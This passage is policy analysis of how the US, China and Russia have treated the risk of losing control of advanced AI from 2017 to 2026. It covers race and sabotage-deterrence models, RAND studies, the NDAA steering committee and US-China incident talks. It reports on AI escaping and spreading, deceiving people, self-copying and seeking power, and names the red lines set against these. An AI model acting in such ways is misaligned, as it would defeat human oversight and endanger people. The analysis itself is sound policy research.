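President Biden issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October. It was the first such memorandum on AI, according to the *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024). In 2017, JASON had expected deep learning to stay narrow, but Biden wrote in the memorandum that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" and saw little sign that the causes of its recent progress were weakening.

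President Biden's main fear was that the United States would lose ground to its strategic competitors. He told agencies to attract foreign experts, protect American AI companies from spies and use the best models in national security work, with safeguards. He also ordered tests for some of the dangers that scientists had described. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The testers would check whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. They would also check whether it could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models, an ability close to that of I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines.

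The National Security Agency, which does electronic spying and protects government networks, was to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the Energy Department was to test them for information about nuclear weapons. Biden told eight agencies, including the Pentagon, to prioritize AI safety research. So the government had identified some of the danger and made offices responsible for assessing it, but the lead office was civilian and could test a company's model only if the company agreed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the memorandum, and the Commerce Department later removed "safety" from the institute's name.

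### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to monitor what trade with China means for national security. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, delivered on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations. The first was for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders manufacturers must fill first. All 12 members voted for the report.

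The US-China commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and added that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence. Its recommendation does not address what would happen if the builders could not control such a system. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (*US China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025) that it was critical for the United States to reach AGI first. The government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, he said, and the commission had mostly left the details to the executive branch.

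The original Manhattan Project is an awkward model because the scientists who joined it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and Germany turned out to be far behind.

### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show why an AI race could end in disaster even if every competitor would rather be careful.

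1. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's speed is its capability minus its safety.
2. The fastest team builds the powerful AI. Its safety level is the probability that nothing terrible happens.
3. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the "enmity" between them, which is also a number from 0 to 1.

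Suppose country A is ahead of country B by 0.2, both know this, and the enmity is 0.5, so B thinks a safe victory by A is half as good as a safe victory of its own. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B can win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so B lowers its safety level and overtakes A.

A can prevent this by cutting its own safety to 0.4. B would now have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth slightly less than 0.2. Letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so B has nothing to gain by overtaking. A wins, as it was always likely to, but the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, A can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. These are the results for a lead of 0.2:

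| Enmity | Value to B of a safe victory by A | A's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |

The commission could find some support here, because a country that is far ahead can be more careful. If A's lead were 0.4 instead of 0.2, its safety level in the middle row would double and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. But announcing a national programme as a race might also make the rival speed up, which would shrink the lead, or increase the enmity, and either would reduce safety. A also has to use its lead to improve safety, and a government that has just paid for a Manhattan Project may prefer to finish early.

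A less obvious result of the model is that secrecy can lower the risk. This happens if each country's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and each regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster. When neither country knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. When both know both capabilities, countries that are nearly equal give up nearly all their safety. The average lead is only one third, so the average risk rises to 67%.

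All these percentages come from invented inputs. The model also assumes that safety always slows development, that there is one winner, and that the loser can respond only by speeding up. Strategists questioned the last assumption in 2025.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a country falling behind in AI could also sabotage its rival's project. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. Eric Schmidt had chaired the national commission that wanted the armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025. Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor.

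Hendrycks and colleagues were most concerned about AI that does AI research with no people involved. If one system could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, its owner could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The first country to do this might learn to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down all their missiles, and so no longer be deterred by their nuclear weapons. Or the country might lose control of the system, which Hendrycks and colleagues thought highly likely in an all-out attempt.

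Every other country would be in danger either way, so rivals would have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues thought these rivals would also have the means to do so. They described a series of increasingly serious actions: spying, hidden tampering that spoils a model's training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical attacks on the same sites, and finally wider hostilities. A government that expected this response would not attempt the project. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

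The theory turns loss of control into a problem that military planners already know how to think about, because their staffs can watch, threaten and attack a foreign data centre. It also has the odd implication that China would be the one to stop a reckless American project.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore opposed the commission's plan. Satellites could easily spot a vast computing centre in the American desert, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not believe China would wait quietly while the United States either came to dominate the world or lost control of its AI. They also feared that officials in a race would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control. By contrast, they noted, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million when Manhattan Project scientists wondered whether the first bomb might set fire to the atmosphere.

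### What has to be true for MAIM to work

Rivals must be able to find dangerous projects and tell them apart from data centres that only run chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules, so that no human inspector learned its secrets. They called this idea speculative. Each government must also know that the others are ready to act, what steps they would take, and in what order, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects so that they would not need missiles, and companies to build data centres away from cities in case of a missile strike.

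Large projects must also stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected that they would for some time. They estimated that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and that hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it. They did not want to rely on this alone, so they recommended that AI companies be secure enough to keep out well-financed terrorists, but considered security against the most capable governments excessive. They also suggested formal understandings not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

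The United States left that treaty in 2002, and it is moving away from the treaty's approach on AI too. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the National Security Agency to develop guidance for defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Few politicians would vote to leave their country's most valuable technology open to Chinese hackers. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the incentives, defending it successfully could be dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of ballistic attack.

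Timing is a problem as well. Nuclear retaliation responds to an unmistakable attack, but a government practising MAIM would have to strike before any attack, based on what it believed about someone else's software. If AI research were running ten times as fast as before, an intelligence report a few weeks old could be badly out of date. The government might destroy an ordinary business if it struck too early, and it would fail if it struck too late. Inspections would help, but a country that hoped to win would have good reasons to refuse them.

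It is also doubtful that governments would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear weapons programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Their example of successful sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

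They answered that most sabotage could be hidden. Training runs often fail on their own, so a spoiled one need not cause a diplomatic crisis. Concealment makes sabotage safer for the attacker but weakens it as a deterrent. Engineers who blame a bug will fix it and start again, and their government will not learn that anyone was willing to stop the project. Actions that would send a clear message are higher on the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greater.

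Hendrycks and colleagues denied that they were advocating attacks on AI facilities. They compared themselves to the analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. They did not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hoped governments would use the time to agree on inspections and then develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision. *Against racing to AGI* treats MAIM as an alternative to racing because the threat would slow both sides.

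Even a flawed version of MAIM might improve on the race in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where a country that was behind could respond only by cutting safety precautions. Knowledge of a rival's progress, which increased the danger in that model, could reduce it under MAIM because a government could object early or leave a harmless project alone. But this benefit depends on the sabotage stopping well short of war, and a theory about how frightened governments would behave cannot guarantee that.

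### RAND takes up the question

RAND's analysts were less sure that they knew what AGI would bring. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, published in February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd set out the problems it might create:

1. A country suddenly acquires a "wonder weapon" that gives it a decisive advantage.
2. AGI changes the economic and political foundations of national power.
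3. People without expertise become able to make weapons of mass destruction.
4. AI systems act in the world as agents with aims of their own, possibly outside human control.
5. The pursuit of AGI makes the world less stable, whether or not anyone achieves it.

The second, third and fourth problems can arise without a hostile government. The list also helps test proposals, because a policy can ease one problem and worsen another. For instance, the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI mainly addressed the first problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues criticised it because of the fourth and fifth.

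In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat to humanity, and then tried to disprove it. For each of three commonly cited dangers, they examined what it would take to kill everyone and what an AI would have to do to make that happen.

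Nuclear war was judged the least likely way for AI to cause human extinction. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that people are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads to kill them all, and that the fallout could not cover all the farmland. The smoke would probably not darken the sky as much as the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs did. Such a war could still kill billions of people.

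The team took engineered diseases more seriously, as a plausible extinction threat, though reaching everyone would still be very hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, many of them in isolated places. That is more than enough to continue the species. To be certain of extinction, an AI would have to keep searching for survivors after society had collapsed.

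They judged that some regions would remain habitable if AI merely sped up the warming that people are already causing. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries or longer, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet too hot for people. An AI would have to arrange production on that scale without anyone stopping it.

Overall, the researchers concluded that it would be immensely difficult for an AI to cause extinction, but they could not rule it out. They thought an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to deceive or persuade people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human help. They also expected most of these disasters to unfold slowly enough for people to respond.

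The first of these requirements is the most questionable. The machines that Wiener worried about had no wish to harm anyone. An AI that wanted to cover the land with solar panels and data centres could wipe out humanity as people have wiped out many other species, by taking what those species needed to live. The four requirements describe deliberate killing better than extinction as a side effect. The study also leaves out cases in which people permanently lose control but survive. Officials can still use the study, because intelligence analysts could look for signs that AI systems were acquiring any of the four.

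In November 2025 Vermeer turned to what governments could do if an AI had already escaped and spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* covers measures against the AI's hardware and networks, and using other software to fight it. None of these options looked dependable. The more drastic ones could do great harm to the people they were supposed to protect, and several would need countries to cooperate in ways they have never practised. A military staff would do this kind of analysis before writing a contingency plan, but this paper came from a think tank and did not commit the Pentagon to anything.

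### A military theorist imagines the last war

Professional military journals were slower to take up the subject, and some of what they published was much stranger than RAND's work. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), published by the Marine Corps University Press in February 2026, opens with a short story. In the story, an American AGI persuades the country's leaders that only it can protect them from China's AGI, and it takes over national defence on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI concludes that it is about to be attacked. Neither system is allowed to harm people directly, so they destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology. Humanity is set back to the seventeenth century and does not know which side won.

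Ben Zweibelson's main argument was that military thinkers were wrong to treat AGI as a larger version of a familiar weapon, because AGI, unlike a nuclear bomb, could change its own purpose, perhaps without its operators noticing. He therefore doubted that ordinary strategy, in which governments use force as a tool of policy, would still apply. He suggested replacing it with "techno-eschatology", a theory of war that allows for a final conflict after which people no longer fight wars, or no longer exist. He also described a "phantasmal war" that AGI would win by wrecking a society's ability to tell what is real, so that soldiers never left their barracks.

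His reasoning about the period before AGI resembles that of Hendrycks and colleagues but is more frightening. He argued that a country about to achieve AGI would be vulnerable only until it could use the technology, so a desperate rival might consider a nuclear first strike. He didn't think a government could see any other emerging danger as justifying such a strike.

Zweibelson's article is a poor guide to what experts believe because it misreports Müller and Bostrom's survey. He wrote that one in three AI experts expected AI to harm or eliminate humanity, but respondents, on average, put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. His remedy is also hard to follow in practice. He wanted the "Free World" to win the race and avoid the existential dangers, but did not explain what it should do if speed and safety conflicted.

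The article is one writer's view, not Marine Corps doctrine. But the Pentagon's scientific advisers called such fears uninformed in 2017, and nine years later a military university's press published an article raising them for officers to read.

### Congress orders a committee

Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2026 to create a committee on AGI rather than a Manhattan Project to build it. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), introduced on 31 July 2025. When negotiators from both houses published their compromise version of the act that December, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported that it kept the committee under a vaguer name, the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee".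 The provision became section 1535 of the act, which took effect on 18 December.

The law differed slightly from the bill. Rounds had asked for a strategy for adopting AGI, with guardrails, goals and new ways to pay for it, such as loans and purchase commitments. Congress dropped the loans and, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), asked instead for a strategy for "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight". It also added a duty, listed first, for the committee to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones and for reducing their risks. The committee must also study how commanders could keep oversight of such systems and whether people could override them.

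The rest of its work is closer to Rounds's plan. The committee must forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, work out how these would affect military operations, assess what adversaries are doing, and develop ways to defend against their AI. Congress did not mention extinction. It asked for guardrails that would keep "appropriate human decision making" in place, but only "to the extent practical". Rounds's bill had defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that Congress left the term undefined, so the committee can decide for itself how far away AGI is.

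The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and the under secretaries for weapons buying, research, intelligence and finance. Congress did not include the under secretary for policy, whose office oversees war planning, or the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command, who would probably have to deal with an AI that interfered with nuclear forces or spread through military networks. It chose officials who buy weapons and equip forces rather than those who write contingency plans, though the defence secretary may add representatives of other offices.

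Congress set four dates or intervals:

- The defence secretary had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026.
- It must meet at least once every three months.
- The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.
- The committee's legal basis expires on 31 December 2027.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, calculated that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report was due. Congress gave it no staff or budget, so its busy members may leave the work to subordinates who can draft a report but cannot settle a serious disagreement. But the committee will exist for eleven months after the report, which would give it time to carry out its recommendations if its leaders cared about them. Basumallik and colleagues noted that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up its work on software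 and autonomous systems.

On 3 March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to request a staff briefing within 60 days. In the letter, included in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that its progress suddenly accelerated, and whether that would give one side a lasting lead. He also asked how China might sabotage American AI development, and whether the United States would notice if China built advanced AI in secret data centres.

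These questions show that Banks takes superintelligence seriously, and several closely resemble those raised by the theory of MAIM. All six subjects he suggested to the committee concern China. He did not suggest studying what the armed forces should do if an American system escaped control, though the law's language about human override would allow the committee to do so.

As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that Hegseth had established the committee by the deadline or that it had held a meeting. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so this is weak evidence that nothing had happened. Congress did order the Pentagon to publish the report due on 31 January 2027.

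## China and Russia, 2017 to 2026

American planners worry about China more than any other rival, but Chinese officials have also written about the danger of losing control of AI, sometimes more plainly than American officials have. They have done so almost entirely in civilian documents, while the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has concentrated on using AI to win wars. Russian officials have published very little about the danger.

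### Civilian policy in China

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The council also told ministries to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". It was mostly concerned about lost jobs, invasions of privacy and threats to social stability. It also wanted AI to support military command, wargaming and equipment.

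Xi Jinping has often called for safe and controllable AI. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, that AI brought risks the country had never faced before, and he called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But "controllable" (*kekong*) is ambiguous in Chinese politics. Officials also use it for technology that China can make and run without foreign suppliers, so a call for "controllable" AI may be as much about reducing dependence on American chips as about preventing a loss of human control. The government was clearer in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, where it called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

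The most explicit warnings come from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 described a future risk of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and "attempting to seize control from humans". The revised version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control a basic principle and treated such a loss as a possible threat to human survival and development. This is close to Bostrom's idea of existential risk, and no American military directive of the period contains anything like it.

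Companies do not have to follow the framework, however, and the rules they must follow deal mainly with other problems.

| Date | Text | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | AI development plan | Growth of the industry, with AI kept "controllable" | Policy that ministries must carry out |
| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Content, data and security of services offered to the public | Binding regulation |
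| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Human control of AI | Diplomatic proposal |
| September 2024, revised September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Loss of control, among many other risks | Voluntary guidance |
| February 2025 | National emergency response plan | AI among the risks that officials must prepare for | Binding on officials |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Monitoring and supervision of AI risks, in general terms | Law |

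The regulation on generative AI does not cover models that developers keep in the laboratory, where a dangerous new system would first exist.

The emergency plan comes closest to contingency planning. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, pointed out in Time in 2025 that the plan lists AI risks alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. That puts AI on the agenda of the officials who organise responses to earthquakes and epidemics. The reference is brief, though, and the published plan has no procedure for an AI system that escapes control.

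### What Chinese scientists have signed

China's most prominent computer scientists have warned about extinction in much the same terms as Hinton and Bengio. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed the 2023 extinction statement. So did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that July that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, said in 2024 that AI was a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, according to The Economist's *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?*

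Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began near Oxford in October 2023. The participants' statements became more specific with each meeting.

- In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers about its behaviour.
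- In Venice that September, they asked governments to agree on "incident reporting, tripwires, and contingency plans" for AI emergencies.
- In Shanghai in July 2025, with Hinton taking part, they called on developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them, and on governments to set red lines that others could verify.

TC260's first framework appeared six months after the Beijing meeting and included self-copying and power-seeking. This doesn't prove that the scientists influenced the committee, because those ideas were already common in the research literature. But some of the scientists had a channel to the government. Xue Lan, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote the 2024 version of Bengio and Hinton's paper on managing AI risks, as did Yao and Zhang.

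Chinese laboratories have also begun to test for these dangers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state backing, developed its own evaluations for extreme risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. Carnegie concluded that the view that extreme risks must be taken seriously was "no longer one-sided".

There is no public sign that the International Dialogues have influenced the PLA. No published Chinese military doctrine or order is known to cite them or adopt their red lines. Chinese scientists may have advised the armed forces privately, and some work in institutions that also do defence research.

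### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese strategists divide modern military history into stages. Mechanised forces fight with engines and armour, and "informatised" forces connect their weapons and sensors through networks. "Intelligentised" forces, the next stage, use AI to understand the battle, choose among plans and direct large numbers of uncrewed weapons. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

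In October 2020, Party leaders ordered the PLA to pursue all three kinds of development together. Two years later, at the Party's congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Party decisions bind every Chinese officer, unlike white papers, which are written partly for foreign readers. The rules that would show how commanders may use AI are harder to find. The PLA issued a new outline for joint operations on a trial basis in November 2020 but has kept the text secret.

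AI appeals to military planners because of its speed. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania found that some Chinese military writers expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) quotes Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese arms maker Norinco (not the scientist of the same name), who predicted that in future battles "there will be no people fighting". He compared older equipment to the hand of the human body and AI to the brain. Wiener had worried about a similar future, but the executive presented it as progress.

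Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, examined 343 AI-related contracts that the PLA and Chinese defence companies had awarded in 2020, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate is old, and because it leaves out secret contracts, it is best read as a minimum for that time.

### Officers who doubt the machines

Chinese officers and defence engineers write about AI going wrong, mostly as a practical problem. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers complained that the PLA lacked good data, adequate sensors, secure networks and reliable ways to test AI, and some doubted that commanders could trust it. They wanted to fix the systems so that the PLA could use more of them. Their complaints resemble JASON's list of weaknesses in deep learning.

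Writers in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned in July 2025 that faulty humanoid robots could cause indiscriminate killing and accidental deaths. They called for legal and ethical research and said that such robots must obey humans. Their article has no legal force. The newspaper publishes the military leadership's position on some matters, but it also prints essays by individual officers, so a cautious article may reflect only the views of the people who signed it.

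The PLA has its own political reason to keep people in charge, because Mao's rule that "the Party commands the gun" still holds. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander in a PLA laboratory* (2024) describes an experiment at a college of China's National Defence University. Researchers built a program that acted as supreme commander in computer wargames and could run large joint operations without human help. They limited its memory to imitate a human commander's forgetfulness. The program had no authority outside the laboratory, since only a human may hold that post. But the Party's concern with control could also favour automation. Leaders who doubt their junior officers might prefer software that always follows orders, though a software failure could change their minds.

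China's diplomats came closest to describing an uncontrollable weapon in a paper for UN talks in April 2018. They gave five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it acts without any human intervention, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it can "evolve" by learning from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. The last is a misalignment concern, raised six years before the International Dialogues set out their red lines. That month China also said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them.

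This is a very weak limit on the PLA. If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, an off switch exempts a weapon even if no officer would have time to press it. In 2022 China added a category of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which people can control and which comply with the laws of war.

### Washington and Beijing discuss AI risk

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The only result was the presidents' understanding on nuclear weapons in November 2024. The Americans had high hopes for the talks, according to four participants quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), but the Chinese delegates dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, instead blame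 a mismatch between the political and technical officials on the two sides. Both accounts may be right, since diplomats can do little with questions about self-copying software when no engineers are present.

Trump and Xi revived the talks at their summit in Beijing in May 2026, with different stated aims. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted "best practices" that would keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's Foreign Ministry spoke more vaguely of the progress of civilisation and the common welfare of the international community. Former American officials told Chow (2026) that the talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), which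 gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept American chip export controls out of the talks. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI at the time.

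He and Xi nevertheless accepted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the results included a communication channel for AI-related incidents, another AI dialogue in November, and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The scientists in Venice had asked for incident reporting two years earlier.

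A Chinese commentary written after the summit shows how far the discussion had moved since Geneva. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two sides begin the November session by defining what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. The commentary specifically mentioned models that escape, a possibility that Chinese delegates had reportedly considered academic in 2024.

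China also wanted things the United States would not discuss. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, supported dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. The Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

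After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the principle of human control well beyond nuclear weapons. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include that pledge. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said only that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good.

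Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military pledge would work. The wording is loose enough that a strike by a single drone might not count as a "major" action, and an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is arguably "involved". Without an agreed text, the pledge is weaker evidence of a limit than the Biden–Xi statement, which both governments published.

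It is also unclear how much of the rest is in operation. Bessent said on 10 November that the governments had begun a new round of talks and were building direct channels for warnings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next formal session as due that month, and no account of it was public by early December. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

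Governments might not use even a working channel, because reporting an escaped model would reveal how advanced it is and that its safeguards have failed. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about sabotage, the report may also show a rival where to strike. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A veteran diplomat writing in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cited the balloon crisis as an example of how mechanisms that exist on paper can go unused.

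There is still a good military reason to build a channel for warnings between the American and Chinese governments. If an American AI agent escaped and began breaking into Chinese power companies, Chinese officers could easily mistake the intrusions for the start of an American attack. A prompt warning, with enough technical detail for them to check it, might prevent that, whatever the two governments think about superintelligence. So far the US Treasury and China's economic officials have led the talks, and it is not publicly known whether either side's cyber command would receive such a warning.

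### Russia and the "ruler of the world"

On 1 September 2017, Putin told schoolchildren in a televised lesson that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He also said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. He promised that Russia would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. News reports mostly quoted the line about ruling the world, which makes the remark sound more like a declaration of a race than it was.

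Russia's national AI strategy, which Putin approved by decree in October 2019 and revised in 2024, has a short passage on "strong" AI that could think and adapt as people do. The strategy says that creating it might have negative consequences as well as benefits, but does not elaborate. In 2021, Russian companies and research bodies adopted a code of ethics with a clause on AI that repeatedly improves itself, the process I. J. Good described. They agreed to cooperate in preventing the threats that strong AI might pose, and said the state should control its use. The code is voluntary and covers only civilian systems.

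Putin came closer to discussing existential risk in his February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He argued that AI research could not be stopped, just as the spread of gunpowder could not be, but that governments would negotiate once they felt its uncontrolled development threatened humanity, as they had over nuclear weapons. He did not propose talks or suggest that the time for them had come.

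None of Russia's 2014 military doctrine, 2021 national security strategy, 2024 nuclear deterrence policy or papers for UN talks on autonomous weapons treats AI as a danger to human survival, though these are the most likely places to find military discussion of the subject. In the UN papers, Russian officials accept that people should control weapons but insist that each state may decide how to do so. They oppose a new treaty, arguing that existing law is enough. An operator could satisfy this version of control by setting a drone's search area and type of target before launch. In November 2026, Putin, Trump and Xi issued a declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no commitment in it on AI.

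The war in Ukraine has given Russia a strong reason to rely less on human operators. A pilot usually steers an attack drone by radio, and jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred metres. Software that recognises the target can finish the attack without the pilot. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI, using an American Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made computer. Ukraine has an interest in publicising foreign parts in Russian weapons, but its specialists had wreckage to examine. It is less certain how often the drone chose its own targets in combat.

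Jamming does not make autonomy inevitable, because both armies also fly drones that trail a thin optical cable, which nobody can jam and which keeps the pilot in control. But the cable can snag and limits the drone's range, so commanders have to weigh human control against reach. Enemy jamming is one of the pressures that might lead people to gradually hand over decisions to machines. Ukraine faces the same pressure and has developed similar software.

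### Six questions for Beijing and Moscow

The answers below concern a permanent loss of human control over AI, not faulty weapons.

| Question | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Do they name it? | Yes, in civilian guidance. Military writers mostly discuss unreliable systems | Barely, in a civilian strategy and a voluntary code |
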